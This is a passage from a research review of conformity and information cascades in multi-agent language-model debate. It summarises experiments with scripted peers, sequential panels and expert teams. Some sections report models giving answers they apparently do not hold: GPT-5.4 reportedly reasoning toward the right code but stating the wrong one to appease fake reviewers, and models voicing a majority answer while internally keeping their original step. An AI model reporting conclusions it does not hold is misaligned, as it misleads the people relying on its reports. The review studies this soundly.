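The human precedent is a series of experiments, published in 1951 and 1956, in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had confederates unanimously give a wrong answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports that people often abandoned a correct judgement once such a group contradicted them, but did so less when one other person dissented. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) draws on Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's 1955 distinction between treating other people's answers as evidence and going along with a group because of social pressure. Treating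 them as evidence is often sensible, since a lone dissenter is usually wrong.

### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn and colleagues ran two rounds of debate in ten groups of three models, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared the majority vote before debate with the vote after it, on 100 questions per benchmark with five random seeds. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. The largest loss, from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, came in a group with one Llama and two copies of Mistral, the weakest model. The largest gain, from 57.8% to 63.4%, was also on MMLU, in the group with one of each model. Many of the other changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

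Models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. Isolation may be only part of the cause, because a right answer that no other model gives is also more likely to be a lucky guess.

Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the models give more weight to accuracy. Political scientists had found that people answer factual questions with less partisan bias when they are paid for correct answers. In the new prompt, the researchers promised the model a payoff for each correct answer and told it to maximise the total, but gave it no new information about which answer was right. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they became more frequent.

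### Changes that happen without peers

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by having five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate tests, all starting from its first answer. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

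The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Without this comparison, many of those changes would have looked like peer influence. Hao and colleagues therefore counted a change as conformity only if the copy kept its answer alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases (29.3%). Of those switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

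| Second answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers only) | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| After reconsidering alone | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| After seeing peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| After seeing answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% |

Reading the other copies' reasoning made individual copies more accurate than reconsidering alone, but it did not make the majority vote more accurate. It corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more text. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that debate among copies of one small model often did worse than a single isolated model on hard benchmarks.

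Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers without peers. On the same benchmark, the rate was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. A raw count of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of conformity unless researchers also measure how often the model changes its answers on its own.

### Peers who all agree on a wrong answer

The other models' answers vary from question to question in an ordinary debate, so researchers can measure the effect of a wrong majority more directly by writing those answers themselves, as Asch did with his confederates. Hussain and Nielbo had 23 open models answer questions alone, then answer again after reading that several peers disagreed. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models changed 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer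 options. Between 84% and 89% of the changed answers matched the peers' answer, which random instability would not explain. When one peer in the group gave the right answer, the share of correct answers that changed fell to 15.3%, 46.0% and 54.9%.

Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. To filter out some of these, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

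Qu and colleagues measured how often peers misled or corrected four small open models, each of which saw only the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their errors, compared with 32.7% when the peers were split. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, because unanimous peers raised the rate of abandoned right answers by 47 points and the rate of corrected errors by only 19.

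The split-group baseline exaggerates the difference. In that group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had three votes and each wrong answer had one. That lead would discourage changes from right to wrong and encourage changes from wrong to right. The gap between 62.9% and 51.5% is a fairer measure, though part of it may be due to the questions a model first got wrong being harder. The models also differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group more than 95% of the time whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its errors.

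In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a log full of irrelevant entries. Every prompt also offered a wrong code as a preliminary guess. Some prompts added that a team of two, three or five AI reviewers would check the model's work and had already agreed unanimously on the wrong code. The reviewers did not exist, and the prompt gave no reasons for their choice.

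With no reviewers, GPT-5.4 found the right code 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the text that surrounded the task. With two reviewers who agreed on the wrong code, its accuracy fell to between 9% and 43%. Gemini fell from 87–100% to 59–83%, while Claude stayed within two points of its starting accuracy throughout. In two of the three sets of surrounding text, GPT-5.4 was more accurate with five reviewers than with two, so accuracy did not fall steadily as reviewers were added.

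Shehata and Li attribute the collapse to the announced consensus. Their evidence is that a single reviewer with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most four points in eight of nine combinations of model and text. In the ninth, however, GPT-5.4 fell from 98% to 25%. The experiment also cannot show whether the reviewers had to agree or one endorsement would have been enough, because no prompt had a single reviewer endorse the wrong code.

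They also argue that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right code and then reported the wrong one to appease the group. Their main evidence is a judge model's score for how many of the relevant facts GPT-5.4 cited in its written reasoning. In one set of prompts with two reviewers, this score averaged 68% of its maximum while accuracy was 23%. However, a model can cite the right facts and still draw the wrong conclusion, and the score doesn't measure motive. In another set, GPT-5.4 was right every time but the score was only 21%, so the score partly measures how much reasoning the model writes down.

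### Reading the premise of an abandoned answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for better evidence inside the models. They asked factual questions that take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid. The model first answered alone. Then three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer taken from another fact, such as Rome, and the model answered again. In the main test, nobody stated the intermediate step, which would be Spain for Madrid or Italy for Rome.

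Ni and Zou used only facts that a model could complete correctly at each step and as a whole, which made up 3% to 9% of the collection. From these, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly before hearing from the peers. A model that gave in had therefore abandoned a correct answer, even though it could also complete each step separately.

The four open models switched from the right answer to the others' answer on 8%, 25%, 39% and 90% of questions. Llama, the highest, was tested with a different prompt format, so its rate is not exactly comparable with the rest. Three of the four never switched on questions about capital cities, like the example above, but did on other kinds of fact, such as the country that contains a person's birthplace.

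Ni and Zou examined the model's internal state just before it began its second answer, to find out whether a model that gave in still represented its original intermediate step, such as Spain. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the Jacobian lens translates the state at one layer into a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the original step ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place or institution. They then averaged the difference over layers they had chosen in advance using other questions. A reading of 0 means the original step ranked in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated one, and 1 is the highest possible reading.

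They repeated the test with the model's own first answer hidden, because a model might recover Spain just by reading "Madrid" in that answer.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Reading after giving in, visible | Reading after giving in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
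| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the original step while giving the majority's answer, so they could compute that step from the question alone. The readings depend on how many top entries are counted. When Ni and Zou left the first answer visible and counted only the top 10 entries, the reading fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three.

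Hiding a model's first answer also changed how often it gave in. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% to 89%, which suggests that seeing its first answer had kept it from switching. Llama gave in less often with its answer hidden, so showing members their first answers does not protect every model.

Ni and Zou then tested whether the original step could still affect the reply. In models that had given in, they strengthened the internal signal for that step and checked whether the first word of the original answer became the most likely next word. At the most effective strength, this happened in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated signal. Strengthening the original step's signal had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou treat this test as exploratory because they chose the best strength after seeing the results.

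The readings show that a model can give the majority's answer without losing the basis for its original one. A unanimous final vote can therefore overstate how far the models' internal computations agree. The readings don't show that a model privately believed its first answer. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, so a model may represent Spain even if the rest of its computation leads to Rome. On average, models that gave in also represented the intermediate step behind the peers' answer.

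A low reading is also ambiguous because it can occur without persuasion. In another test, nobody tried to persuade the models, but a coordinator ordered them to give a certain wrong answer regardless of what they believed. They complied almost every time, and the readings fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 for the others.

Internal readings were not a reliable way to recover correct minority answers either. In unscripted debates among three copies of a model, Ni and Zou used the readings to infer which candidate answer each copy favoured internally, then counted those inferred answers as votes. After the first round of discussion, this vote was no more accurate than the ordinary vote for any model. It was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 81% for the ordinary vote.

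### The argument that debate adds nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate leaves a model's expected chance of being right unchanged. In their theory, a model assigns a positive weight to each possible answer and chooses among the answers in proportion to those weights. Let a be the weight on the right answer and A the total weight, so the model is right with probability p = a/A. During a round of debate, the model reads n answers, including its own previous one, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If c of the n answers are right, the new probability is

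p′ = (a + c) / (A + n).

Now suppose that the models whose answers it reads are, on average, also right with probability p. The expected number of right answers is then np. Since a = Ap, the expected new probability is

E[p′] = (Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In the contract example, a model might start with weight 4 on 60 days and 6 on 30 days, so it is right with probability 0.4. If it reads five answers and two are right, that probability stays at 6/15, or 0.4. Three right answers would raise it to 0.47, and one would lower it to 0.33. These gains and losses cancel on average.

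The vote's accuracy can still change under the theorem, because all five models update on the same five answers during the round, which makes their next answers correlated. With the weights in the example, a vote of five is right 31.7% of the time before the debate and 32.5% after one round. If the weights were reversed, so that each model began with a 0.6 chance of being right, the vote's accuracy would fall from 68.3% to 67.5%. In both cases, debate moves the vote's accuracy slightly closer to that of a single model.

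The result depends mainly on the assumption that a model responds only to how many peers give each answer. Under that assumption, a sound argument moves a model no more than a bad one, so the theory leaves out the main reason to expect debate to help. The result also requires a model's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the model is. Choi and colleagues extend the theory to unequal models by tracking a group-level quantity instead, but the theorem is still best read as describing debate in which reasons don't persuade models.

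Their experiments support the claim that most of the gain comes from voting. They compared a plain vote among five copies of a model with nine forms of debate, on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% with one answer, 76.9% with the plain vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

The evidence that debate leaves the chance of being right unchanged is weaker. On a set of arithmetic problems, a single Qwen answer was right 81.4% of the time, but the vote after three rounds of full debate was right only 67.0% of the time. That drop is hard to reconcile with a steady share of correct answers. Debate did better than the plain vote on some other benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, where Qwen scored 85.7% after two rounds and 83.0% without debate, a difference of eight questions out of 300.

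Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which any copy that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, about 12 points higher than without this protection. The method needs the answer key and also preserves lucky guesses. Two practical versions instead steered models towards the previous round's majority answer. They scored about 76%, slightly below the plain vote, and would tend to protect the majority's answer even when it was wrong.

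### When arguments correct a model

Debate can spread right answers as well as wrong ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports both effects in simulated groups of a DeepSeek model. Without messages from peers, 26.3% of groups agreed unanimously on the right answer and 4.7% on a wrong one. With messages, the figures rose to 54.0% and 32.0%. In the model's reasoning mode, 91.0% of groups agreed on the right answer without messages and none agreed on a wrong one. Messages lowered correct consensus to 88.3% and raised wrong consensus to 11.7%. In this task, discussion helped many groups that had not reached the right answer separately, but it helped little when the model usually solved the problem alone.

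A model can follow a right answer only if some peer gives one. Among GPT-4o copies that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, Hao and colleagues found that 49.2% had no correct peer. In a separate test, they gave a model answers from four peers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer made little difference against three wrong ones, and the overall pattern is close to what simple vote-counting would produce.

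Having models give reasons for their answers does not solve the problem by itself, because false reasons also persuade. Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed especially likely to be misled and had one peer offer a wrong answer. GPT-4o accepted it 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reason and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible argument specific to the question. Adding such an argument raised the acceptance rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus.

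Telling models to resist their peers can also make them correct fewer of their own errors. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, which asks a model to reflect on its answer, raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 points. It also lowered the share of errors that they corrected after hearing the right answer by 15.3 points. All five methods that required an immediate answer had both effects. When Hao and colleagues urged the copies most likely to follow a peer to answer independently, harmful and helpful changes both became less common, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

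Hussain and Nielbo found a partial exception to the usual trade-off between resisting errors and accepting corrections. When models reasoned step by step before giving their second answer, they kept their right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often. This happened only on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the trade-off remained even with step-by-step reasoning.

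Whether a model can check the disputed answer thus seems to matter more than whether its peers give reasons. In the contract example, a model that answered 30 days can look for the amendment that a dissenter cites and read it. A model that has to recall an obscure date has no comparable source to check, so it has little evidence besides the number of peers that disagree.

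## When each model sees the answers given before it

In the debates described so far, every model answers once before it sees any other answer. Many systems instead run their models in sequence, where one model drafts an answer, the next reads that draft before answering, and so on. Only the first answer is independent. Later models may follow earlier ones and stop adding their own evidence, which is called a *cascade*. As a result, no model may write down the right answer, even if a later one would have given it on its own.

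### Why careful reasoners follow a wrong lead

Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of such cascades in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently published another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their simplest model, a question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand. Each member has private evidence, called a *signal*, that points to the right answer with probability p, which is above one half. Members answer in turn, seeing the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. Each reasons correctly from those answers and its own signal, and tosses a coin if the two possible answers seem equally likely.

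Suppose the question is whether the notice period is 30 or 60 days, and p is 0.7. The first member gives the answer its signal points to, so the second can infer that signal. If the second member's own signal agrees, it repeats the answer. If not, the two signals cancel and the second member tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two members have both answered 30. The third member knows that the first had a signal for 30, and that the second either had one too or had a signal for 60 and tossed a coin. The probability of two such answers is p(1 + p)/2, or 0.595, if 30 is right, and (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 0.195, if 60 is right. The odds are therefore about 3 to 1 in favour of 30. A signal for 60 favours 60 by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, so the third member answers 30 whatever its own signal. The fourth member learns nothing from that answer and faces the same choice, as does everyone after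 it.

If the first two members give different answers, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. This happens with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the line ends in a wrong cascade is therefore the chance that the first pair starts one, divided by the chance that a pair starts any cascade at all:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7 this is 24.7%, compared with 30% for a single member and 9.9% for a majority vote of nine independent members. A longer line barely helps, because 79% of lines are in a cascade after two members and 96% after four. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that a long line improves on a single member by less than half as much as it could if everyone saw the signals.

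Cascades can override a correct majority as well as a correct minority. If seven of nine models have signals for 60 and two have signals for 30, a vote on independent answers gives 60. If the two answer first, all nine answer 30. In a random order, this panel ends up at 30 about 14% of the time. Likewise, a panel with only two signals for 60 ends up at 60 about 14% of the time, whereas a vote would always give 30. The correct minority prevails in those cases by chance, depending only on which models answer first.

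### The song experiment

The theory cannot settle how language models will behave, because they lack information about how reliable their evidence is and may not weigh it correctly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The test adapts Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and some could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each one.

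Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have seen them in training, and presented only their titles and lyrics. Each simulated listener was a separate run of a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It read the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 listeners chose without knowing what others had recommended. Eight populations of 720 saw each song's running total of recommendations, with the titles in random order (weak influence). Another eight saw the totals with the most recommended songs at the top (strong influence). The totals started at zero in every population, so they counted only recommendations from its own earlier members.

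The researchers measured how far each population moved from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i)),

where p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in the influenced population and q(i) is its share in the independent one. D is 0 if the shares are identical. The models' average was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio is smaller under strong influence because sorting the list affected people much more. The models did not become more independent, and 12 of the 13 diverged further when the list was sorted.

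Populations of the same model also ended up with different hits, depending on what their first members had recommended. The table shows how well a song's success was predicted by its share in the independent population and by its share among the first 30 listeners in its own population. For the second, success means the song's share among all later listeners. The figures are correlations, averaged over the models in each group.

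| Population | Independent share, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

For people, the first 30 listeners predicted success better than independent shares did only when the list was sorted. For models, the first 30 were the better predictor in 12 of 13 cases under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. The extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Under strong influence, its first 30 listeners predicted later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while independent shares hardly predicted success (0.118).

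More capable models followed the totals less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence. The highest-scoring model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the trend may or may not continue in stronger models.

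Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether populations corrected themselves. They split each population's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 populations, and the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the changes went in both directions and averaged near zero under strong influence. The model populations might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

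The comparison with humans is loose because the people in Music Lab listened to different songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. The limit of four songs also strengthened the effect, since a song that nobody picks gets no recommendations. When listeners could pick 12, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

A more basic limit is that song choice has no right answer, so the experiment measures how far visible totals distort a model's own preferences but doesn't directly measure accuracy. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026), in which copies of a small model decided whether to share political posts, has the same limit. A copy almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but shared it far more often when 20 of 100 had. The number of earlier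 choices shown can therefore affect a decision even when the proportion stays the same, which may matter for panels.

### Sequences on questions with right answers

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), Gong, Zhang and colleagues studied the shortest possible sequence, which has two models. They gave the second model the evidence it needed to answer a question, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database, and tested whether a message from the first model changed its answer. Across five second models and five benchmarks, there were 2,667 cases in which the second model was usually right without the message. With the message, it was wrong in 297 of them (11.1%). The highest rate for any one model and benchmark was 32%.

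The average understates the danger of a wrong message, because it includes cases in which the earlier model was right. Where the researchers could check, 90% of the lost answers followed a wrong message. In 77 of the 82 losses they examined closely, the receiver had copied the earlier model's wrong answer. Being asked again does not explain this, because on database queries GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 right answers after reading a message but only two when it had a second attempt without one.

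Preventing models from seeing earlier answers would also do harm. When the earlier model was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on the three benchmarks where Gong and colleagues tried it.

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested panels made up of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, changing only the order in which the models answered. The models took turns for four rounds, each given all earlier responses, and the majority of their last answers became the panel's answer. The researchers tested ten pairings of models on about 800 multiple-choice questions.

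| | Strong model last | Strong model first |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's accuracy | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| Strong model's answer prevailed | 58.8% | 79.8% |

The second row covers questions on which the strong and weak models disagreed when asked alone and the panel adopted one of their two answers. On their own, the weaker models averaged 41.3% and the stronger ones 62.3%, so the panel beat its best member in either order. Xu and colleagues did not compare the panel with a plain vote on independent answers, so their experiment shows the effect of speaking order but not whether speaking in turn is worthwhile.

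The result seems to contradict the theory, in which letting the best-informed member go first can make errors more likely. If the first member is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, everyone defers to the first and the line is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 24.7% if all are equally accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. But that order works only if the senior judge can hold out against the others. In the theory, a strong last member knows that agreement between two weaker members is weak evidence. The strong models in the experiment apparently gave that agreement too much weight, even though it came from two copies of one model and the second copy had already read the first one's answer.

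Models do not always follow earlier answers. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon repeat a trading experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader had a private signal about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with about 20% of the professionals'. The models relied too heavily on their own signals and missed profits by ignoring the information in earlier trades.

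The market may explain part of the difference. When the price moves with each trade, it already reflects earlier choices, so a trader's own signal is the main information left to add. The trading models also received their evidence as an explicit signal, whereas a model answering a factual question may have only its own recall. But explicit evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the receivers in Gong and colleagues' study had it too and still copied wrong answers.

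It is also unclear whether larger models cascade more or less. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while small ones agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20%. It concludes that later large models repeat the first one's decision, which is hard to reconcile with the song experiment. However, large models that share the same errors would produce the same figures without influencing one another. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a comparison with answers given independently, like the one Hashemi and colleagues made.

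### What breaks a cascade

The surest remedy is to collect every model's answer before any model sees another's, and to count those answers. Asking a model to answer alone first is not enough if the system then uses its revised answer. Gong and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, and models that had already answered alone gave way to wrong messages just as much as models that had not.

A random order stops the same member from leading every time, but each line can still reach the wrong answer. A system could run several lines in different orders and take the majority of their results. For the panel with seven signals for 60 and two for 30, five random orders would cut the risk of reporting 30 from 14% to about 2%. That takes 45 answers, while nine independent answers would have favored 60 by seven to two.

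If members must answer in turn, they can pass on their evidence along with their verdicts. In the theory this removes the problem, because the ninth member then has all nine signals and is wrong only 9.9% of the time, the same rate as the vote. Members can also convey their evidence by reporting a probability. After two members answer 30, the third would put the chance of 30 at 57% if its own signal pointed to 60, and at 88% if it pointed to 30, so later members could tell which signal it had. Language models' stated confidence is too unreliable to convey evidence that precisely. A quotation from the amendment would work better, since the next model can check it.

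A conclusion can still sway a model when evidence comes with it. Gong and colleagues changed only the stated conclusion of a message, leaving the rest of its reasoning intact, and the receiving models' accuracy changed significantly in four of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Passing on the evidence without the conclusion should remove that part of the effect. General warnings that a message might be wrong helped a little, and pointing out the actual mistake helped most, but a system can do that only if it has already found the mistake.

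Members that trust their own evidence slightly too much also protect the group. If every member facing a tie followed its own signal instead of choosing at random, the chance of a wrong cascade at p = 0.7 would fall from 24.7% to 15.5%. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they prompted the strong model, which answered last, to be less agreeable. Its answer prevailed more often (68.4% of the time), and the panel's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. When they also prompted the weaker models to be more agreeable, the strong model prevailed 71.4% of the time but accuracy slipped to 67.2%, probably because the weaker models gave up some answers that the strong one needed.

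## Discussion that ends in compromise or required agreement

A discussion can also end without a vote. The members can compromise on an answer between their own, or the system can keep them talking until they agree. Compromise works best on numerical questions, where an answer can be partly right.

### Averaging numbers

Suppose four models estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One estimates 100 and the other three estimate 160. A majority vote gives 160. Averaging gives 145, which is closer to the true value but still wrong, and which none of the models estimated.

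A simple identity shows how much averaging can help. If the answers are x₁ to xₙ, their average is x̄ and the truth is θ, then

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their answers. This follows from writing each error xᵢ − θ as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because the deviations from the average sum to zero. In the example, the members' average squared error is 2,700 and the spread is 675, so the squared error of the average is 2,025, or 45².

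The squared error of an average equals the mean squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, so it is never larger than that mean. The average can still be less accurate than the best estimate. With two estimates, the average beats the better one only if they err in opposite directions and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the truth is 100, estimates of 90 and 125 average to 107.5, which is closer than either. Estimates of 110 and 125 average to 117.5, which is worse than 110.

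Averaging does little for models that all err in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), using 529 problems that required rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and demographics. They averaged the logarithms of the estimates, so that an answer ten times too high counted the same as one ten times too low. Across ten small models, about 87% of the squared error came from a model's consistent bias on each problem. Averaging five samples from one model reduced the typical error by only about 6%. With 30 samples, at least one was within a factor of ten of the reference value on 57.3% of problems, but the average was that close on only 33.4%.

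Mixing models helped much more. Five models from different developers had a typical error of 1.95 powers of ten, and the best had 1.80, but averaging their estimates reduced the error to 1.45. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a vote among the same five models scored 2.5 percentage points below the strongest member. Averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions, but a vote can only choose one of the answers. The size of the errors is uncertain because about a quarter of the reference values look implausible. When Fortuna and Bertalanič left those problems out, the consistent bias still made up 82% of the squared error.

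### Questions without a middle

An average is useful only if being closer to the truth makes an answer better. In the contract example, 45 days is closer to the correct 60 than 30 is, but a company that gives 45 days' notice still misses the deadline.

A yes-or-no question has no intermediate answer. If one model answers that the amendment applies and three answer that it does not, they can agree only if one side changes its answer or they choose vaguer wording, such as "the amendment may apply in some circumstances". Both sides can accept that sentence because it doesn't answer the question. It also hides the dissenting model's definite answer and the reason for it.

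Probabilities, however, can be averaged. Suppose the amendment applies, and one model gives this a 95% chance while the other three give it 20%. The average is 39%, and by the identity its squared error (0.38) is lower than the models' average squared error (0.48). But the company has to choose a notice period, and if it acts on the answer that the average makes more likely, it will make the same wrong choice as a majority vote. The average also hides the disagreement, since four models that all gave 39% would produce the same figure.

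### Teams that do not follow their expert

Rankings also allow compromise, because an item can move up or down a few places. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) used this to study whether a team of models follows a member that knows more than the others. The members first answered alone, then debated for four rounds in random speaking order. The majority of their final answers became the team's answer.

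Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates. The score is the sum of how many places each item or candidate is from its correct position, so lower is better. Each four-member team was made up of only Claude 3.5 Haiku, only GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. Pappu and colleagues made one member an expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking.

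| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Telling the team who the expert was hardly helped on the two survival tasks, even though members were instructed to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid averaging. Failure to recognise the expert was therefore not the main problem. Performance fell when most members lacked the expert's information, but four experts who discussed the task did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion by itself did not cause the loss.

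In one conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low in the moon ranking because the crew would be on the sunlit side, in spacesuits that control temperature. Another member said both sides had valid points and proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such turns in about 30 conversations per task, all with the expert named. They then compared the counts with how far each team fell short of its expert. A positive correlation means that the behaviour was more common in teams that fell further short.

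| Behaviour | Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives ground | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

None of the Lost at Sea correlations was statistically significant, nor was the Moon Survival correlation for experts holding their position. The other correlations fit the idea that compromise dilutes expertise but do not prove it, because a team whose members start further apart has more to compromise about and may also end up further from the expert for other reasons.

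A change in the instructions provides better evidence. An automated search for a better prompt on the moon task produced one that included the claim that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. With this prompt, the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Across teams of two, four and eight, the correlation between team size and shortfall was between 0.32 and 0.59, depending on the task and on whether the team knew who the expert was. Each team had one expert, who made up half of the smallest teams and an eighth of the largest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having more members from the effect of having a smaller proportion of experts.

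### The same teams on benchmark questions

Pappu and colleagues then gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The team for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert questions, consisted of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At-least-one-correct accuracy |
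|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 73% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
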